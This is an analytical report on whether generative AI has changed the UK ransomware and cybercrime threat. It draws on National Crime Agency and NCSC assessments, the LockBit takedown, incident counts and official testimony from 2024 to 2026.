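The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has proposed that the NCCU collect the missing evidence. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), published by the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security on 31 March, found that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but that there was widespread evidence it was accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. Ransomware is not among those examples, although phishing often leads to it. According to BABL AI's *AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication,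 Warns UK Security Report*, the institute's report also named WormGPT and FraudGPT as tools available on dark web forums and Telegram.

The Alan Turing Institute's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCCU. The Home Office would fund the taskforce, which would act as a single point of contact for AI-enabled crime, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). It would collect data from across UK law enforcement to record how criminal groups use AI, and work with industry and national security bodies to make AI harder for criminals to adopt.

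The NCA said it would "closely examine" the recommendations, according to The Register's *Alan Turing Institute* (4 April 2025). It is unclear whether a taskforce followed. If the NCA published even the totals from such a log, outsiders could see whether police were finding specialised criminal chatbots, malware written with ordinary models, or mostly people using the same tools as everyone else.

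The government's AI Security Institute also studies the criminal misuse of AI, with help from government experts on serious crime. It has warned that models small enough to run on a phone could reduce barriers to criminal use. The institute does not investigate crimes, so it needs bodies such as the NCA to tell it which tools criminals are using.

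## Has AI changed the ransomware threat that the NCA measures?

In its yearly assessments covering 2024 and 2025, the NCA found no overall change in the cybercrime threat to the UK. Cybercrime did more harm in 2025 than the year before because a few ransomware attacks were extremely costly, but the NCA did not attribute those attacks to AI. In January 2024, both agencies expected AI to increase ransomware, but the NCA's assessments show little sign of that so far. They don't rule out an increase, though, because the NCA counts only the incidents that victims report, and it was disrupting the biggest ransomware groups over the same period.

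### A level count in 2024

The National Crime Agency received reports of 547 ransomware incidents in the UK between 1 November 2023 and 30 October 2024, compared with 560 in the previous 12 months. A fall of about 2% means little by itself, but it followed many years of growth in the threat. In his foreword to the 2025 assessment, Graeme Biggar credited law enforcement with halting the "seemingly unstoppable growth in cybercrime", but warned that the threat might increase again as criminals regrouped.

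The count gives every incident the same weight, so an attack that locks a small firm's files counts as much as the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a pathology service, which led London hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments.

The 2025 assessment's chapter on cybercrime does not mention AI. The finding that there had been no "widespread adoption" of generative AI by organised criminals is in a separate chapter on technology and applies to all serious crime. The NCA expected criminals to use generative AI more in 2025, especially for child sexual abuse, cybercrime and fraud.

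One of the NCA's predictions from January 2024 held up well: no other kind of cybercrime replaced ransomware that year.

### The LockBit operation

The NCA partly credited the disruption of two ransomware groups, LockBit and BlackCat, for keeping the count level. LockBit was the most prolific group up to that point, with more than 2,350 victims in 112 countries. That figure comes from its leak site, so it probably leaves out victims who paid.

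In February 2024 the NCA led an international operation that infiltrated LockBit and shut down its infrastructure. James Babbage told MPs on the Business and Trade Sub-Committee in July 2025 that, on the day of the operation, investigators took down 11,000 web domains and 40 key servers across nine countries, closed 14,000 accounts and froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The FBI disrupted BlackCat at about the same time, with help from the NCA.

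The operation also damaged LockBit's reputation among criminals. Babbage wrote in *Charting the Future of Organised Crime*, a 2024 RUSI commentary, that investigators had retrieved detailed technical data on LockBit's affiliates. Other groups then tended to turn those affiliates away to protect themselves. The NCA later saw more ransomware groups than before, but none had anything close to LockBit's former market share.

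This makes it harder to test Babbage's January 2024 claim that AI was increasing the number of cybercriminals. When a dominant group collapses, its members may reappear under several new names, so a rise in the number of groups does not show that more people have turned to cybercrime.

Babbage told the sub-committee that ransomware had been doubling every year before the operation. If the NCA's count had doubled again, it would have reached about 1,120 instead of 547. This comparison is rough, because Babbage did not say what measure had doubled, and the 12 months covered by the count began more than three months before the operation. The 2025 assessment says only that disruption "contributed to" keeping the number nearly static.

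### More harm from the same threat

The 2026 assessment compares the year to 30 September 2025 with the year before. The National Crime Agency found no overall change in the cybercrime threat, which it still called very high, but judged that harm had likely increased.

It judged the threat mainly on criminals' intent, capability and opportunity. Their intent had not changed, and for the vast majority it was to make money. Their overall capabilities "did not increase in 2025". Only their opportunity had grown, because people and businesses depended more on online services.

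Most ransomware attacks were no more serious than those of 2024. A small number caused the extra harm, and the NCA named four victims: Marks & Spencer, Co-op, Jaguar Land Rover and the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit organisation, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, more than any previous cyber event. The NCA said the damage was large enough to affect gross domestic product. Slaughter and May's *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* (2025) put the cost to Marks & Spencer at more than £300 million.

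Costs like these depend heavily on who the victim is. An attacker with ordinary skills can do severe damage to a manufacturer with a long supply chain, so one very expensive year is weak evidence that attackers have improved.

The NCA did see one change in method, with some criminals getting more out of social engineering than before. Attackers from English-speaking countries, including the UK, had an advantage because they were native speakers and understood their victims. Babbage had described these attackers to MPs as loose networks of people, usually aged about 15 to 25, who call themselves "Com" networks and want status as much as money. Some had practised manipulation on vulnerable children and then used similar techniques to talk their way past company help desks. Scattered Spider, which Computer Weekly linked to the Marks & Spencer attack, is the security industry's name for one such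 network.

The NCA did not mention AI when it described these attacks. Both agencies are most confident that AI improves criminals' language, and native speakers need that help least. The attackers may have used AI for something else, such as researching employees.

The same reasoning suggests that the threat could grow. The NCA expects translation tools to help offenders who don't speak English target UK victims more plausibly over the next five years. If those tools become good enough for a live phone call, Russian-speaking groups, which include far more technically capable criminals, could copy what worked in 2025.

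### Can barriers fall while the threat stays level?

The same 2026 assessment that found no increase in capability also said that AI tools were lowering barriers to entry. The two findings can be reconciled partly because the second covers all serious and organised crime. The NCA thought AI's effects were most visible in child sexual abuse material and fraud, and less visible in cybercrime.

Even in those two areas, it found no change in the overall threat in 2025. Losses from investment fraud rose by 55% in the first half of the year, to £97.7 million, but it still rated the fraud threat as unchanged. An unchanged rating can therefore coincide with considerable change within a threat, and it does not show that criminals have little use for AI.

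Lower barriers can also increase the number of offenders without making established gangs more capable. If most of the beginners who can now attempt crude attacks fail, few of their attempts will lead to reported incidents. This fits the NCA's finding that AI-generated malware was improving only incrementally, and the complaints on criminal forums that AI tools did not work. It also means that lower barriers had not yet made much difference to ransomware.

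Under-reporting is another possible explanation. Babbage asked MPs to help make fast reporting to the police normal, which implies that it was not. But under-reporting would hide growth only if victims had become less likely to report. If the share who report stays about the same, the count is too low every year but still shows the right trend.

Reporting could have fallen. The NCA's William Lyne said in June 2025 that more groups were stealing data and extorting the victim without encrypting anything. A company whose systems still work can keep an attack quiet more easily. Babbage thought that the break-up of the market had limited the scale of attacks, and smaller attacks attract less attention. Neither official said that reporting had fallen.

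The hardest possibility to rule out is that AI increased the number of attacks while police action reduced it. One year without a rise or fall can't separate the two effects. The following year is a better test, because Babbage told MPs in July 2025 that the plateau was "probably" short-lived. The NCA later found that the threat had not risen in the year to September 2025 either. Either the disruption lasted longer than he expected, perhaps with help from later operations, or there was less underlying growth for it to offset. The 2026 assessment's discussion of ransomware gives no new incident count that would help decide between these explanations.

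The NCA's findings are consistent with each other. AI was making some crimes easier to attempt, but by September 2025 this had not made cybercriminals as a whole more capable.

### Cheaper tools and a more open market

NCA officials have also attributed lower barriers to causes that have little to do with AI. In his 2024 commentary, Babbage cited both the services that criminals sell to one another for ransomware and fraud and the adoption of AI. In his evidence to MPs a year later, he treated these as separate causes.

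He said that AI, by automating some of the earlier stages of a fraud, was removing limits on how many victims a gang could reach. The limit had first been the number of people in a call centre and then, more recently, the number of people gangs could traffic into scam compounds.

Babbage said that DragonForce lowered the barrier to entry for ransomware. It supplies tools that individual criminals build into their own ransomware, and it played what he called a "bit part" in the Marks & Spencer attack. Its customers are an even looser group than LockBit's were. A regional police unit that specialised in DragonForce found the message Marks & Spencer had received quite different from others it had seen. Babbage thought this unsurprising, because such varied criminals use the tools.

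This is a problem for the NCA whether or not AI is involved. Its operation against LockBit worked partly because so many affiliates depended on one organisation and trusted it, whereas a supplier of parts gives investigators less to infiltrate.

Lyne was more direct in an interview for Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity 2025* (2025). He said that barriers to entry were falling because criminals no longer needed the same language skills and could buy tools that were more powerful, cheaper and easier to use than those of ten years earlier. According to the article, he said that the rise of generative AI was not the cause.

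Lyne meant Russian, which newcomers traditionally had to speak, as well as having coding skills and a reputation among other criminals. English-speaking groups such as Scattered Spider showed that this was no longer true. Lyne did not attribute this change to AI translation, but it could have helped to open up the market, and the 2026 assessment says that it makes international collaboration between crime groups easier.

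Lyne's remark is the clearest public statement on this question from anyone working on ransomware at the NCA, and it is evidence against AI having changed the threat. That evidence is limited, because the words about generative AI are the journalist's paraphrase and Lyne spoke about ten months before the AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

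The NCSC's Richard Horne, who gave evidence alongside Babbage, also saw continuity. He said attackers' core techniques were not changing that fast and many attacks exploited kinds of weakness that had existed 20 years earlier.

### The record to December 2026

The NCSC's figures follow a similar pattern to the NCA's, although they cover attacks by states as well as criminals. According to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*, its incident team handled 430 incidents in the period covered by its 2024 review, up from 371 the year before. In that review, the NCSC said criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it did not say how many of the extra incidents involved AI.

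The total then levelled off while the incidents became more serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as "nationally significant", compared with 89 a year earlier. That is nearly half of the incidents it handled, up from about a fifth. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that incidents in the more serious "highly significant" category rose from 13 to 18, the third yearly increase in a row.

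These numbers can't be used as a count of ransomware attacks. The NCSC received 1,727 tips in the year to August 2025 and took on only those that needed its support, so the total depends partly on its threshold for giving support. Many incidents also appear to involve states. In the year to May 2026 the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents that affected critical national infrastructure and the organisations supporting it, and Horne said in the lecture reported by RUSI that about 75% of them were probably linked to states.

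The NCSC's tone has changed more than its figures. In 2024 it expected AI to benefit cyber defence more than attackers. By November 2026 Horne was warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. His reasoning, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), was much the same as in the spring. He argued that attackers were using AI to exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale, rather than to invent new kinds of attack. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributed those weaknesses to "tech on the cheap".

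Officials supported the warning by citing the number of flaws that software suppliers were finding and fixing. Large suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. AI was clearly finding more flaws, but Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC called it "highly likely" that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale, but thought it unlikely to change their basic goals.

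The NCA has said less about AI and hacking. In its annual report for 2025–26, published in July, the National Crime Agency (2026) repeated that the cybercrime threat was very high and that a few major incidents had increased the harm. It did not mention AI in the pages on cybercrime, but in those on fraud it said that criminals increasingly used AI to find victims and expand their operations. Biggar wrote in his introduction that technology, including AI, was increasing the scale and accessibility of crime.

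The report covers the year to 31 March 2026, so it ends just before the AI Security Institute's results on simulated corporate networks. All of the NCA's published ransomware assessments therefore cover a period before AI models could carry out such an attack by themselves.

### What the NCA has done about AI

In January 2024 the NCA promised to target criminal use of generative AI and to adopt the technology itself. It has published more about its own use of AI than about its work against criminal use. During 2025–26 an internal team called the AI Agility Hub ran a series of pilots, and the NCA reported in July that some tools for operational use were moving into early deployment. It said that AI had freed up officers' time, but did not name the tools or say how much time they had saved.

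The agency also planned to automate more of the work at its Child Sexual Exploitation Referrals Bureau, which received 93,000 referrals from online companies during the year. It did not say how much of this automation would use AI.

It is harder to tell how far the NCA has targeted criminals who use AI. The clearest enforcement has been against child sexual abuse. The 2025 assessment refers to "recent substantial convictions" of people who used generative AI to make illegal images, but does not name the agency that investigated them.

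The annual report does not describe any of the year's cybercrime operations as action against AI. In November 2025 the UK and its allies sanctioned a "bulletproof" hosting provider, a company whose servers criminals had used for ransomware and other malware. After an NCCU investigation, two people were charged in September 2025 over the 2024 attack on Transport for London. The NCA issued 241 Cyber Protect Notices, which warn organisations and individuals that they are at risk and advise them what to do.

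Some of this work may have affected criminals who use AI. An advantage of targeting shared services is that attackers lose their servers whether a person or a model wrote the malware. For the same reason, the NCA's results can't show how much of the crime it disrupts involves AI.

Staffing may limit both parts of the promise. Babbage told MPs in 2025 that NCA officers could earn at least twice as much working in cyber security at a financial company, or £20,000 to £30,000 more in the police. The agency has since begun training some specialists itself through TechX, a two-year apprenticeship it runs with other police bodies. The first group finished its opening 16-week course in October 2025.
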